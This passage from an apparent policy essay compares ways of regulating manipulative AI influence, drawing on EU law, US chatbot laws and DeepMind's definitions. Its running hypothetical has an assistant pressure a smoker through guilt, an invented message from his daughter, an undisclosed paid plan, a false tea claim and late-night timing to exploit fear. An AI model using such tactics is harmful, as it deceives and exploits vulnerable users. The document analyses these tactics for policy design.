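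In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under the EU's stricter rules for large online services, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). These services must assess and reduce the risks their design creates for society. OpenAI can be at fault for a poor assessment even if nobody proves that ChatGPT manipulated a particular person.

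Several US states, including California, New York and Connecticut, have passed laws on companion chatbots, and California's law lets people sue without waiting for a regulator to act (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). This gives a user with an unusual complaint a better chance of a hearing, but different courts may have to interpret the same words before a higher court settles what they mean.

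### What a laboratory looks for

Google DeepMind defines beneficial persuasion as using facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). King's example of manipulation is an AI that uses fear to pressure someone into an ill-informed decision that damages their health.

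These definitions pair honest methods with good results and tricks with bad ones, which leaves mixed cases unclassified. The assistant might invent a message from the smoker's daughter that gets him to quit, which is a trick that benefits him. It might also give him accurate facts about a plan he can't afford and lead him to buy it, which harms him. The plain message is also hard to classify, because it combines a true fact with a father's fear and serves his interest. The gap may not matter much to a laboratory looking for the worst dangers, but it would matter to one writing rules for everyday conversation.

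DeepMind has also introduced an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold for identifying models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The threshold measures capability, so a model far below it could still nag or deceive the smokers it talks to, and one above it might never do so.

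EU law requires a similar search for dangers. Developers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, which the Commission says include harmful manipulation, biological weapons and cyberattacks. They can meet these duties through the voluntary Code of Practice, which most of them have signed.

The AI Act also exempts research done before a system goes on the market. A laboratory may build a model that uses manipulative techniques and test it, as DeepMind did with paid volunteers. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company that tried different sales messages on its ordinary customers could not avoid the ban by calling it research.

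### Four ways to draw the line

Rules on AI influence mostly use one or more of four methods: they list forbidden tactics, make harm a condition of a violation, require disclosure, or leave the decision to a named judge. The AI Act uses all four. We can see what each method contributes by applying it alone to the smoker's messages. As before, the sales message doesn't reveal that the assistant's provider owns the plan, and the assistant believes the tea works.

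| Rule | Plain message | Paid plan | Useless tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals to guilt | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No false claims | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No significant harm | Allowed | Allowed, unless the price is ruinous | Forbidden if it is likely to keep him smoking |
| Say that you are an AI | Allowed with a label | Allowed with a label | Allowed with a label |
| Say who profits | Allowed | Forbidden as written | Allowed |
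| Let a judge decide | Very probably allowed | Depends on the price, the hour and his trust | Depends on whether the judge requires fault |

**Listing tactics** can be neutral in all three senses if the list is concrete enough. Two engineers with opposite politics should agree on whether a video contains a frame too brief to see. Raters agreed almost perfectly on whether a companion app had ignored a goodbye, though much less on whether it had guilt-tripped the user. But lists go out of date, and a system trained to make sales may discover tactics nobody listed. Longer lists can also prohibit helpful statements. A ban on appeals to guilt, for example, would stop the assistant from telling a father something true that might save his life.

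A rule that **requires harm** is neither value-free nor aim-neutral, but it has the advantage of allowing friendly tricks that hurt nobody. It can also be fairly judge-neutral when the harm is plain, such as if the tea kept the man from quitting. The Commission would then probably reject the excuse that the assistant had simply made a mistake. It is willing to accept that a chatbot's accidental false statements are not deception, but this is harder to argue for a system deployed in health care, where errors can do serious damage. Under the Act, the authority would also have to show that the false claim impaired his decision. A rule that requires harm misses hidden influence that turns out well and small losses spread over many people.

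**Requiring disclosure** comes closest to neutrality with the least burden. Anyone can check whether a label is there, and the rule is the same for campaigners on the left and right. It also helps people with different views of manipulation. Once they learn who sells the plan, a smoker who dislikes hidden interests can stop reading, and another can buy it anyway. But the drafter has to choose what people should know. The smoker can't learn about the company's profit from a notice that the assistant is an AI, or about the tea from a notice about profit. Disclosure also does little against pressure that works even when people can see it.

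Under a more demanding version, the assistant would have to be comfortable telling the smoker how it was trying to influence him. It could easily tell him that it mentioned his daughter because it thought she might be his best reason to stop, but it would struggle to admit that it waited until two in the morning because frightened people spend more. This version covers timing and motive, which labels don't. However, it is less neutral because the result depends on what the influencer is ashamed of, so a company that sees nothing wrong with exploiting panic would pass.

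**Leaving it to a judge** suits cases that no drafter foresaw. The judge can consider the price, the hour and the man's reliance on the assistant together, as courts do in undue influence cases. The ruling settles the case for the parties, but it isn't judge-neutral, since another judge might have decided differently. Appeals can narrow such differences, but they are expensive, and few people will sue over a €40 quitting plan.

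A duty to reveal who profits seems the best of these rules for the paid plan. It addresses the main difference between that message and the plain one, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how frightened a father should be. It would be a poor rule for the tea, where a ban on false health claims works better. Drafters who choose a separate rule for each kind of wrong may never need a definition of manipulation that covers them all.

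### Who gets to write the definition

Whoever defines manipulation gains some power over what others may say. A government could call its opponents' arguments manipulative and its own campaigns public information. It could do this in good faith, since senior officials and mayors in the nudge experiments judged the same technique more favorably when it served a cause they liked. An AI lab has similar power through its model, because a rule against political manipulation can easily become a rule about which political arguments people hear.

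In Europe, the Commission holds much of this power. It wrote the guidelines, its AI Office enforces the ban against many of the leading chatbots, and it decides whether a practice breaks the ban when a national case goes through the EU's review procedure. Its guidelines include people's opinions and beliefs among the things a system can distort, and they cover harm to society as well as to individuals. An official who wanted to suppress an unpopular chatbot could cite that wording.

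The official could also apply the ban only if all its elements were present, including significant harm, and the Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. When respondents to its consultation suggested banning AI-generated personas in political messaging, the Commission concluded that the practice did not appear to meet the threshold. This is some evidence of restraint, but the guidelines are not binding and a different Commission could rewrite them.

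The reply is that having no definition also favours whoever is doing the influencing. The company chooses the assistant's training rewards, holds the transcripts and knows which messages sell. If no rule defines manipulation, the company in effect decides what counts, and the smoker has no standard to cite when he complains. He is also at a disadvantage in the conversation, since AI models have out-argued champion debaters in experiments.

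This reply is strongest for commercial influence. It is weaker for politics, where many parties try to influence the public at once and can answer one another. An official with power over the definition is often one of those parties. The smoker would also have some protection without a special rule for AI, under existing law on fraud, consumer protection and undue influence.

How much a rule endangers speech depends heavily on what officials must judge to enforce it. A duty to disclose who pays for a message gives them little control over its content, whichever side it supports, but a ban on influence that "undermines autonomy" gives them much more control, because they have to decide which arguments a free person could have found convincing.
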